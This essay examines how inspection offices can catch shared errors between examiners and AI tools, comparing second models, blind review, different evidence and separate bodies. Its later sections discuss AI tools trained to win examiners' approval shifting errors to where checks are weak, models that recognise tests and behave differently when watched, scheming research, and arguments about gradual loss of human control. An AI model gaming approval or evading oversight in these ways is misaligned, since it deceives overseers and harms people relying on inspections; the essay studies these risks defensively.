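Reopening the cases affected by one shared error doesn't prevent the next, but to catch that sooner, an office can have each case checked by people or tools that differ from one another. It could buy a second AI model, have examiners decide before they see the tool's answer, look at another kind of evidence, or have a separate organisation do the second review. Some of these options cost far more than others, and some reduce shared errors less than they appear to.

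The earlier calculation allows a rough comparison. In that office, the tool is wrong on 5% of cases, examiners defer to it 80% of the time, and unaided examiners are wrong on 15%. The comparison assumes that a case takes one hour with the tool and two without it, and that an arbitrator spends two hours on each disagreement and always settles it correctly. It also assumes a second model that is wrong on 5% of cases and whose errors have a correlation of 0.4 with the first model's, close to the average Kohli measured among nine AI models.

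| Second opinion | Wrong findings that get through, if people and tools err independently | The same, if unaided examiners err on half of the cases the tool gets wrong | Hours per case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A second examiner with the same draft | 3.5% | 4.1% | 2.1 |
| A second examiner with another model's draft | 1.7% | 2.1% | 2.2 |
| A second model, run after the examiner signs | 1.9% | 2.0% | 1.2 |
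| A second examiner with no draft | 1.1% | 2.6% | 3.4 |
| The tool itself, after an examiner has decided without it | 0.8% | 2.5% | 2.4 |

Every alternative lets through fewer errors than a second examiner with the same draft. The second model takes the least of people's time, because they are needed only when it disagrees with the signed finding. The ranking otherwise depends on whether people and tools find the same cases hard. If they do, an unaided examiner lets through more errors than the second model. The unaided examiner's errors correlate less with the first examiner's (0.17 against 0.30 for the model), but an unaided examiner errs three times as often as the model. An office should therefore count how often two opinions are wrong together, and not simply choose the pair with the lowest correlation.

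### A second AI model

Writing several versions of a program used to multiply its cost by the number of versions, but language models have made extra versions much cheaper, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). A second AI tool may likewise add little to an office's expenses beyond the fee and testing. Whether that expense is worthwhile depends on how much the second tool's mistakes differ from the first's.

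*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined this with more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Picking at random among the three wrong options would have produced a match a third of the time. On another set, where most questions had ten options, the models matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks. Matching errors are the more dangerous kind for an office that compares two tools, because two different wrong answers would show up as a disagreement. When findings are yes-or-no, two wrong answers always match, so comparing them can't reveal the error.

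The supplier is a weak guide to how different two models are. Pairs from the same company matched more often on their errors, but only by about 2 percentage points on the first set and 7 on the second. One pair from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two. In Kohli's panel, the three pairs with the most similar errors all came from different companies. When he kept only the best model from each of the seven companies, the panel was worth 1.9 independent votes, slightly fewer than the 2.2 from all nine models.

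An office could compare two models with the measure in Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Like Cohen's kappa, it allows for chance agreement, which here means the agreement that independent models of the same accuracy would reach:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two models each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly and their answers are independent, both will be right on 49% of questions and both will choose the same wrong option on 3%, so their expected agreement is 52%. If they actually agree on 76%, their similarity is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.5, on a scale where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. Two different wrong answers count as a disagreement. The full version of the measure also uses the probability each model gives each option, so a model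 that puts 51% on "yes" counts as close to one that puts 49% on it.

Goel and colleagues applied this measure to 130 models and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even though the comparison left out pairs from the same developer. Kim and colleagues found the same tendency. This is a reason to expect newer models, which neither team could test, to make even more similar mistakes. But they may still share fewer errors, because they make fewer. For example, two models that are each wrong on 5% of cases, with an error correlation of 0.4, are both wrong on 2.2% of cases. If each is wrong on only 1%, both are wrong on 0.8%, even with a correlation of 0.8.

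*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) reports the experiment closest to an examiner's work. In it, 28 models approved or rejected items in four tasks, such as judging whether evidence supported a claim. Running the same model again was almost useless as a second opinion, because the median correlation between its errors on the two runs was 1.00. For models from different families, the average correlation was about 0.6.

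That 0.6 is a "latent" correlation, so it isn't directly comparable with Kohli's 0.39. Each answer is taken to depend on whether an underlying score passes a threshold, and the latent correlation measures how closely two models' scores move together. For models that err on about a third of items, as Kohli's did, a latent correlation of 0.6 corresponds to an ordinary error correlation of about 0.4, so the two preprints roughly agree. Li and Hai also give a formula for the error that remains however many models vote. If each model is right 80% of the time and the latent correlation is 0.6, the majority vote of an unlimited number of models would still be wrong in about 14% of cases, compared with 20% for a single model.

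Agreement among many models is also weaker evidence than it seems. When all nine of Kohli's models gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors had been independent. Prompting them to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. The models' main task was to judge how pairs of sentences relate, and Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree. An office with clearer questions may therefore get better results.

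None of these averages can replace a test of the two models an office is considering, which it can do by running both on a thousand files with known answers. If each model is wrong on 50 files, the errors would overlap on two or three files if they were independent, 21 or 22 if their correlation were 0.4, and all 50 if they were identical. Someone should then read the files that both models got wrong. For the care-home office, a second model that reads struck-out entries correctly would be valuable even if it shared every other fault with the first, while a low overall correlation would not help with those entries if both models misread them.

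### When the inspected party uses the examiner's model

An office can choose its own models but not those of the people it inspects. Suppose a care home uses an AI model to compile a monthly summary from its medication records, and the model treats struck-out entries as valid. The office's tool, which runs on the same model, makes the same mistake when it checks the summary against the scanned records. It reports a match, so the file shows no discrepancy.

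If 5% of the summary's entries are wrong, and the office's model errs independently at the same rate, the model will miss about 5% of the home's errors. If the two sides' errors have a correlation of 0.4, it will miss about 43%. If both sides use the same model for the same reading task, it may miss nearly all of them.

Kim and colleagues showed how this happens in experiments that used one AI model as a judge, with its answers as the marking key for other models. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked their right answers as wrong when its own answer was wrong. A tool that misreads a home's records could therefore mark the home's correct summary as faulty.

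Goel and colleagues had nine models mark written answers from 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for the marked models' accuracy. For instance, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, and 67% of a Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model had scored only 41% and the Llama model 51%.

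Those judges relied on what they had learned in training, whereas an inspection tool usually has records to compare, so the bias in an inspectorate might be smaller. But an inspected home has an incentive that the models in these experiments lacked. It can run a draft submission through the office's model and revise it until the objections disappear. Some of those revisions will fix real problems, but others will only remove what the tool would have noticed, even if the home doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

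A second examiner who reads the same submission offers little protection, because the error arose before the submission reached the office. The office could require homes to declare which model and version they used, and record the answer in its dependence register, but some homes won't know or won't say. A safer rule is to check a random share of all submissions against the original records, by hand or with a different model. Banning homes from using AI would be hard to enforce and would mostly burden small homes that have no staff to spare for paperwork.

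### Having the examiner decide first

The same examiner and the same tool can produce more independent errors if the office changes the order in which they work. In Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, a person and an AI each judge a case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, the answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. When people are right with probability *p* and the AI with probability *a*, and their errors are independent, the procedure is right with probability

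*pa* + *p*²(1 − *a*) + *pa*(1 − *p*)

The first term covers cases where the person and the AI are both right. The other terms cover cases where only one is right and the tie-breaker sides with that one. With *p* at 85% and *a* at 95%, the result is 96.5%, compared with 93% for an examiner who works from the draft and defers 80% of the time.

Berger and colleagues compared this procedure with ordinary AI advice on ten datasets, including ones on skin cancer, faked videos and predictions of rearrest. The procedure was more accurate on all ten, by 4.45 percentage points overall. When the ordinary advice came with explanations, the procedure still did better in 11 of 16 comparisons and worse in three. Those three all involved spotting fake hotel reviews, a task at which unaided people were barely better than chance. The researchers calculated these results by combining answers that people had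 already given. In a working office, the tie-breaker would probably know that the case was in dispute and might take more care over it, or might guess which answer came from the tool.

For shared errors, the cases where the AI was wrong matter more than the average. In those cases, the independent procedure was right about 12 percentage points less often than people who had received the AI's advice. When the AI wrongly contradicted these people, they kept their own answer 80% of the time. An independent tie-breaker rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time, because people tend to make mistakes on the same cases as the AI.

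The procedure therefore works better in an office whose examiners often defer to the tool than in one whose examiners rarely do. If examiners defer 80% of the time, an examiner who has the draft errs on 83% of the cases the tool gets wrong. The independent procedure, with an ordinary examiner to break ties, would lower this to 28% if unaided examiners err on 15% of those cases, but only to 75% if they err on half. Before changing the order of work, an office needs to know how often its unaided examiners err on the cases the tool gets wrong.

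The change also adds work. Examiners lose the draft and most of the time it saved them, and between 22% and 49% of cases in the ten datasets needed a tie-breaker. One way to get more from this extra work is to have the best examiners break the ties. When a high performer did so, the procedure beat AI advice by 17 percentage points for the weakest third of first examiners and by 5.6 points for the strongest third.

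An office with several models could instead show the examiner all of their answers. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested this with 260 online workers on tasks such as predicting a person's income from a short profile. Each worker answered, saw advice from one, three or five AI advisers, and then could change the answer. Every adviser was right 70% of the time. Workers were more accurate with three advisers than with one on two of the three tasks (about 74% against 71% for income), and five advisers brought no further gain.

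When all three advisers gave the same wrong answer, people who had started with the right one kept it only 21% to 42% of the time, depending on the task. When one adviser disagreed with a wrong majority, they kept it 60% to 75% of the time. Unanimity also made people more willing to accept correct advice. But the researchers had chosen simple statistical models with varied predictions as the advisers, and language models that share errors would probably be unanimously wrong more often. An office that runs a second model should therefore keep that model's answer from the examiner until the finding is signed, and use it to pick the cases that need another look.

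### A different method or kind of evidence

Two models can misread the same page in the same way, but a count of the tablets in the medicine cupboard doesn't depend on the page. Suppose a home received 60 tablets, and the tool reads its record as showing that staff gave out 42. That should leave 18. An inspector who counts 20 knows something is wrong, whichever model read the record. The count requires a visit, though, and it won't show which entry was misread or whether somebody gave the right number of tablets to the wrong resident.

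Fixed rules are cheaper. A short program could send every page with a struck-out entry to an examiner who works without the draft. Like suspending the tool for those files, this would take the care-home office about 50 extra hours a year and cut the errors on them from 40 to about three. Somebody has to know about the weakness before writing such a rule, but a more general rule, such as one that compares tablets delivered with tablets given and tablets left, can catch faults that nobody predicted. Fixed rules can also cause shared errors, as Michigan's unemployment claimants found, so they are safer for sending cases to a person than for deciding them.

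Nuclear regulators have long worried that backup systems could fail together with the systems they back up. When staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) review a plant's digital controls, they follow its *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), which warns that a hidden design defect can go undetected in normal testing and then disable several supposedly redundant systems at once. Identical requirements and unnoticed shared resources can cause such failures, as can identical software.

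US rules require a reactor to have two independent systems for controlling the nuclear reaction, based on different design principles, one of which must use control rods. A second set of rods from another manufacturer would not be enough. Similarly, the care-home office could count tablets as well as read records, since those two checks differ more than two models reading the records would.

The regulators don't treat diversity as an absolute requirement, though. In 2023 the Commission agreed that applicants could use risk estimates to show that a plant has enough protection, and in some cases do without a separate automatic backup for digital controls. The NRC also warns staff in its guidance not to rely solely on a published method for scoring a system's diversity, because nobody has benchmarked it. Regulators in other countries agree that plants need protection from common-cause failures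 but accept various ways of demonstrating it, according to Nuclear Plant Journal (2019). An inspectorate has even less basis for a diversity score, and would do better to ask what single fault could defeat both of its checks.

### A separate body

A separate organisation with its own staff, tools and budget is usually the most expensive difference to build in. Unlike a second model, it adds people who have no reason to defend the first finding. The Spanish police who disputed the FBI's fingerprint identification of Brandon Mayfield had this advantage, as well as evidence of their own. But people who work separately can still make the same mistakes.

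The classic demonstration is *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986). Engineers had hoped to make software safer by having several teams write the same program and letting the versions vote, which works best if the versions fail on different inputs. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at universities in Virginia and California each write a program that uses radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor missile. They told the students not to discuss the project with one another, then ran every version on a million random test cases and compared its output with that of a heavily tested reference program.

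Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But on some tests, eight programs failed together. This would have been very unlikely if the programs had failed independently. Even if each had failed on 1% of inputs, more than any of them did, a million tests would have included such a case in only about one of 5,000 repetitions of the experiment. The students had reported difficulty with similar parts of the problem.

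Some supporters of the technique disputed the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it. The experiment used student programmers and a single program, so the size of the overlap may not apply elsewhere. It shows only that extra versions help less than the independence calculation suggests, not that they are useless.

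All 27 students worked from one specification, much as two oversight bodies might work from shared guidance. If that guidance doesn't explain how to treat a struck-out entry, examiners in both bodies may guess the same way. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier project in which two specifications were written independently and compared before anyone wrote the software, which exposed faults in the specifications. Two oversight bodies could do the same with little effort by each writing their own guidance from the same law and comparing the results.

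They may also share a tool, as the VA and its inspector general did. Even using different models might not be enough to avoid shared errors. Kim and colleagues simulated firms that each picked an AI model at random, ranked the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with only 0.3% if the rankings had been unrelated. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job. Still, several inspectorates that rank care homes with different models could easily overlook many of the same homes.

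An office also cannot prove by testing that another body's errors are independent of its own when both are highly accurate. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, make this argument about software that must almost never fail. An inspectorate's standards are lower, but the arithmetic is similar. To be reasonably confident that both bodies are wrong on fewer than one case in 1,000, the office would need to test about 3,000 cases with known answers and find no joint errors.

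### The case for a single tool

A manager might reasonably prefer to use the best available tool everywhere and avoid these complications. Two homes with identical records should get the same finding. In the office above, two unaided examiners would disagree on about a quarter of cases, while two examiners with the same draft would disagree on only 7%. If the office divided its cases at random between two models, a home's finding would sometimes depend on which model was used.

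The best tool may also be better than a mixture. On one of Kohli's tasks, the best single model was right 84.2% of the time and the panel of nine 77.7%, and the panel didn't beat its best member by a meaningful margin on any task. An office needs cases with known answers to find out which model is best. Dividing cases between tools is an especially poor way to diversify, because no case gets a second opinion. If one tool is wrong on 3% of files and the other on 6%, sending half of the files to each produces 45 wrong drafts per thousand, compared with 30 if the better tool handles them all.

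A single tool is also easier to correct, because one repair fixes it for every examiner and one search of the register finds every affected case. With three tools, the office must look for three sets of faults, with a third as many cases in which to notice each one. The care-home office would see only about 17 files with struck-out entries per tool each year.

These are good arguments against diversity for its own sake, but the last one assumes that somebody notices the fault. Relying on a single tool makes a fault easier to fix but less likely to be discovered. If the care-home office discovers its tool's fault after one year, it has 40 findings to correct, and after five years it has 200.

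The argument from fairness is also weaker than it looks, because a tool that treats identical records identically can still treat similar homes differently. Suppose two homes gave residents the same wrong doses, but one has a neat record and the other has corrections written over struck-out entries. The tool reports the first home and clears the second every time.

In the office above, a single tool is the better choice if it errs on fewer than 2.25% of cases, because it then can't increase the number of errors that get past two examiners. It also tends to be better where the office could give only a few cases a second look anyway, or where appeals expose mistakes quickly. It does worst when it wrongly clears dangerous places, because few people will appeal those decisions.

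### Every decision or a checking sample

The choice depends largely on whether the office needs diversity in every decision or only in a sample that it uses to check the tool. Suppose the office handles 10,000 cases a year, and all of the tool's errors are among the 500 with struck-out entries. For the table, suppose also that people and tools otherwise err independently and that arbitrators are always right.

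| Arrangement | Hours a year | Wrong findings left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One tool and one examiner | 10,000 | 700 |
| The same, with 400 cases re-examined blind, and unaided work on struck-out files once the sample reveals the fault | 11,460 | 360 |
| A second model on every case, with an error correlation of 0.4 | 11,650 | 187 |
| A second model that misreads the same 500 files | 10,740 | 415 |
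| An examiner decides every case before seeing the tool's answer | 23,700 | 75 |

The sample prevents 340 errors a year and takes about four hours per error prevented, although the benefit starts only once somebody has found the fault. Having examiners decide every case first would prevent another 285 errors a year, at about 43 hours each. That much time might be justified where a wrong finding could lead to a death, but not where it would delay a certificate.

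A second model looks like the best value if its errors are different from the first's. But an office that has only the two models can't tell whether it is in the third row or the fourth. In the fourth, the models disagree less often and the arbitrators have less to do, which looks like an improvement. Blind re-examination from the original records would show which row applies, so a second model should supplement the re-examined sample rather than replace it.

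The sample loses its advantage if the tool's errors have no pattern. It would then correct only the 24 or so wrong findings it happened to include, at about 40 hours each, and would not identify a kind of case that the tool should stop handling. Having examiners decide every case first would prevent 625 errors at about 22 hours each. Scattered errors are therefore a reason to put more checking into individual decisions.

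Most offices handle both more and less serious cases, so they can mix the arrangements. Where a mistake would be dangerous or hard to reverse, examiners could decide before seeing the tool's draft. They could work from the draft on the rest, with a second model running in the background. The blind sample should cover both groups. An office that can adopt only one of these measures should choose the sample, because without it nobody will know whether the others are working.

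## When the tool's errors come from what it was trained to achieve

The tool in the imagined care-home office misreads struck-out entries by accident, and nothing in its training rewarded that error. But systematic errors can also come from the goal developers trained a tool to achieve, or from the model's own aims, and either would weaken some of the remedies described so far.

Developers can rarely train a tool on whether its findings are true, because someone would have to establish the truth for thousands of files. They may instead use a goal that is easier to measure, such as how often examiners accept the tool's drafts. Examiners usually accept accurate drafts, but when an inaccurate draft is more likely to be accepted, training favours the inaccurate one. A model could also have aims of its own, though this is still conjecture for inspection tools. It would then produce good findings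 only as long as they served those aims.

The source of a tool's errors matters to an office because it affects where they fall. Accidental errors fall wherever the tool is weak, and examiners will catch some of them. Training the tool to produce work that examiners accept concentrates errors where examiners are least likely to notice them. A model with aims of its own might also behave differently when someone is checking. A supplier that skewed the tool on purpose would create much the same difficulty. The boundaries between these sources are blurred, though. In *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay on how AI could go wrong, Paul Christiano argues that there is no clean line between a system whose stand-in goal has broken down completely and one that isn't pursuing that goal at all.

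### A tool that learns what examiners accept

Suppose a supplier tunes an early version of the care-home tool to maximise the share of drafts that examiners sign unchanged. Of the office's thousand files, 150 have an obvious fault, such as a missing signature, and 50 are faulty because of struck-out entries. When the tool correctly reports a fault, examiners sign the draft unchanged 70% of the time. Otherwise, they reword the description before it goes to the home but keep the finding. When the tool wrongly drafts "in order", they sign it 10% of the time if the fault is obvious and 80% if it is a struck-out entry. These figures are invented.

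Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a formula for what such training does in the ideal case. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training AI models on people's ratings.) The probability of each possible answer changes in proportion to

old probability × *e*<sup>*βr*</sup>

where *r* is the answer's reward and *β* is how hard the training pushes. Here the reward is the chance that an examiner signs the draft unchanged. On struck-out files, a wrong draft earns 0.8 and a correct one 0.7. If the tool starts out wrong on a fifth of these files, the odds of a wrong draft are 1 to 4. With *β* at 30, training multiplies them by *e*<sup>30 × 0.1</sup>, or about 20, which makes them 5 to 1. On files with obvious faults, the wrong draft earns far less than the correct one, so training practically eliminates it.

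| | Before tuning | After tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong drafts on the 150 files with obvious faults | 60 | 0 |
| Wrong drafts on the 50 files with struck-out entries | 10 | 42 |
| Share of all drafts that are correct | 93% | 96% |
| Share of all drafts signed unchanged | 90% | 94% |
| Wrong findings that examiners sign | 14 | 33 |

The tuned tool is more accurate, and examiners accept more of its drafts, but the number of wrong findings they sign more than doubles. Training has replaced errors that examiners would have caught with errors that they miss. (The table assumes that files without faults always end with the right finding, and that examiners sign 99% of those drafts unchanged.)

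This kind of training amplifies errors the tool already sometimes makes, so the damage depends on how often it made them beforehand. If the tool had started out wrong on only 1% of struck-out files, the same training would have raised that to about 17%.

Next, the signed findings become training data. Before the tuning, 8 of the 50 struck-out files were archived as "in order", compared with 33 afterwards. A new version that simply learns the most common finding for each kind of file will now draft "in order" for all 50, even if the supplier has stopped training on acceptance. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) also found that retraining a model on data influenced by its own outputs can make it more useful while amplifying its biases. The loop tends to be more stable if the model reproduces the proportions in its training data instead of always giving the most likely answer.

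The office would struggle to anticipate this because it gets only 50 struck-out files a year, and distinguishing an acceptance rate of 80% from one of 70% takes about 300 wrong and 300 correct drafts on such files. Acceptance data pooled by a supplier from a hundred similar offices would cover 5,000 such files a year, so the training could exploit a difference that no single office could detect.

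A tool that ranks cases can also go wrong when it is updated on records that its own scores have influenced. Suppose a home has a 40% chance of a violation if nobody inspects it and 10% if somebody does. The tool scores it at 40%, inspectors visit, and the records then show a risk of 10%. The updated tool scores it at 10%, nobody visits, and the risk returns to 40%. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, show that repeated updates can make a score swing between two values like this, or settle at a value that includes the score's own effect on the risk.

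Deferring to a tool can also hide the fact that it is getting worse. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) describes simulations in which clinicians trusted a risk model to different degrees. In one scenario, excessive trust substantially delayed the discovery that the model had deteriorated, but in another it made little difference.

### Evidence from chatbots and coding tools

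Companies already train AI tools on whether people accept or reject their suggestions. Cursor, which makes software for programmers, uses this data to retrain a tool that handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor reported that a new version made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase and people worked as much as before, they accepted about the same number of suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). Most of the improvement would then have come from leaving out suggestions that people would have rejected. That is welcome in a coding tool, because programmers can write the missing line themselves, but a suggestion left out by an inspection tool could be a fault that nobody reports.

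The best-known failure came in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that made it noticeably more sycophantic, so that it pleased and agreed with users at the expense of sound advice. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway, then began withdrawing it within days.

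An inspectorate might take longer to notice such a problem. ChatGPT's users could see the flattery for themselves, but a draft that wrongly clears a home looks just like a correct one. The testers' unease is the most useful lesson for an inspectorate, because it was the only warning before the launch. The equivalent would be one or two examiners who keep saying that the new version's drafts read too smoothly.

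Human approval doesn't always push a model towards error. Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. They scored the replies with publicly available reward models, which imitate human ratings. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. When they then picked the highest-scoring reply from larger and larger sets, agreement with the user's mistake became more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

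They also conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who writes a request also rates the reply, because people may favour answers that match their own beliefs. An examiner who asks for a draft and then decides whether to sign it is in that position, but nobody has yet tested the conjecture.

A sycophantic tool that echoed each examiner's leanings would make different errors for different examiners, though it would still be useless as a check on them. Errors become uniform when the supplier pools data on what all the examiners accept and trains one tool on it, so that the training reflects the blind spots the examiners share.

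*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), a widely cited paper, seemed to show directly that this kind of training misleads people. The researchers trained a model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers. In one version, human evaluators' approval rose by 9.4 percentage points while correctness barely changed, and the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 47% to 70%.

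However, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* reports serious faults in the training setup. The system that scored the answers wasn't given the stories, and the model was given extracts that were usually too short to work out the answer from. In a rerun with the full stories and a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. The rerun covered only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the part with human evaluators. The paper accepts that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but the original figures are a poor guide to how often models do so.

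The correction is useful to an office in its own right. An examiner who signs drafts without opening the medication record gives the tool the same kind of feedback as a scorer that was not given the story. Examiners' acceptance is a much better training signal when they have read the source.

### From shared deference to a gradual loss of control

Christiano's essay extends the problem of stand-in goals to whole societies. He contrasts reducing reported crimes with preventing crime, and expects machine learning to widen such gaps because it can search through a vast number of strategies for improving whatever people measure. He argues that people will notice the gaps and improve the measures at first, but that the systems will eventually become too complex for people to correct unaided. If AI optimised a police force to reduce complaints, for example, the force might end up hiding its failures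 and suppressing the complaints.

The second half of *What failure looks like* is about models that seek influence. Such a model would do well in training because that is how it would gain influence, so a test for good behaviour might select the models best at passing it. Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce such models. In his worst case, a "correlated automation failure", many automated systems fail together and people can't recover.

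*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control without any AI trying to take it. In its account, governments serve people partly because people vote and protest, and partly because governments need people to do the work. Officials can question or refuse orders. As AI takes over that work, the second safeguard weakens, even if every system meets its specification exactly. Oversight boards might remain but struggle to exercise real control, and any review of AI decisions might depend on more AI.

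Correlated deference would fit into this argument at that last point. Inspectorates and audit offices are among the ways a society discovers that its other institutions are failing. If their findings came to share the errors of the systems they inspect, the failures could continue behind good inspection results. But the support for the argument gets thinner with each step:

| Step in the argument | Support, as far as oversight bodies are concerned |
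| --- | --- |
| Institutions adopt AI widely | Well documented, for instance at the FDA and the IRS |
| Officials adopt some of its errors | Experiments, mostly outside inspectorates |
| Checks that share the AI's errors miss them | The calculations, and a few older cases without modern AI |
| Training on approval moves errors to where checks are weak | Some evidence from chatbots |
| Institutions can't correct themselves even once harm appears | Conjecture: Horizon's errors lasted about twenty years, but Amsterdam dropped its model after a pilot |
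| Failures in government, the economy and culture reinforce one another until people can't recover | Conjecture |

The larger argument also depends on how AI develops. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues, among others, for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. An inspectorate's problem doesn't depend on such progress, because a mediocre tool that never improves can still mislead everyone who uses it.

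### Models that recognise tests

A test case with a known answer shows how a tool behaves in ordinary work only if the tool treats it like an ordinary case. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, reported on training meant to reduce "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. They trained two OpenAI models to reason about written rules before acting. According to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

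That could mean that the training removed most of the behaviour, or that the models got better at recognising tests. OpenAI acknowledges that such recognition may have affected the results, and Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) gives the same warning. The researchers designed artificial situations to bring out covert behaviour, so 13% isn't a rate for everyday use. The models also predate GPT-5, so the figures are limited evidence about the tools an office might buy now.

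A tool that recognizes tests could distort an office's results even if it has no aims of its own. Suppose a tool is wrong on 5% of ordinary files but only 1% of files that look like tests, perhaps because its training included many similar ones. If it treats 80% of the planted files as tests, the office will measure an error rate of 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.8%. Planting more files would make this estimate more precise, but it would still be too low.

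This problem affects known-answer cases only when the office uses them to test the tool. It doesn't arise when someone at the office writes a wrong draft to see whether examiners catch it, because the tool isn't involved. Blind re-examination also avoids the problem if the office picks its sample after the tool has written its drafts, because the tool could then do well on the sample only by doing well on all the files.

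### Reasons for doubt

Offices buy different systems, so one skewed tool wouldn't mislead all of them. This is a good reason not to put every inspectorate on one government-wide tool. But using different systems offers only limited protection, because models from different companies often make similar errors. Suppliers that train their tools on what examiners accept may also converge on the same errors, since examiners everywhere are busy and find the same things tedious to check.

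Outside evidence can also expose the errors, as it did in the historical cases, and training on examiners' acceptance cannot remove it. But this evidence arrives late and mostly exposes false accusations. If a supplier also trained its tool to avoid complaints, the tool might learn to clear more homes.

The idea that a tool might have aims of its own deserves the most scepticism, since all six historical cases can be explained without it. An inspectorate would be wrong to spend much of its budget on this possibility alone. The checks that work against a tool trained on acceptance would also help against one with hidden aims.

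### Remedies that still work

Blind re-examination from the original records is the most robust check, because the people who determine the right answer haven't seen the draft. Random inspection of cases the tool didn't flag is nearly as robust. The dependence register is still useful, but it should record what the supplier trained each version to achieve, including whether that was examiners' acceptance.

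Override counts become the least reliable check when a tool is trained to win examiners' acceptance. That training rewards the tool for avoiding overrides, so a falling count may mean only that the training worked. A second AI model is also less useful as a check if its supplier trained it on the same examiners' decisions. Fixing one fault may not last, because the next round of training could bring it back or move the errors to another kind of file that examiners seldom check. After each retraining, the office therefore needs to check a new random sample of files and retest the old fault.

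The office can also change what the tool learns from. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing a model's agreement with false beliefs, but someone applying it must know which beliefs are false. An inspectorate can get that knowledge by re-examining cases. It could give the supplier half of the re-examined cases as training data, in place of findings that examiners merely accepted, and keep the other half secret to check the retrained tool.
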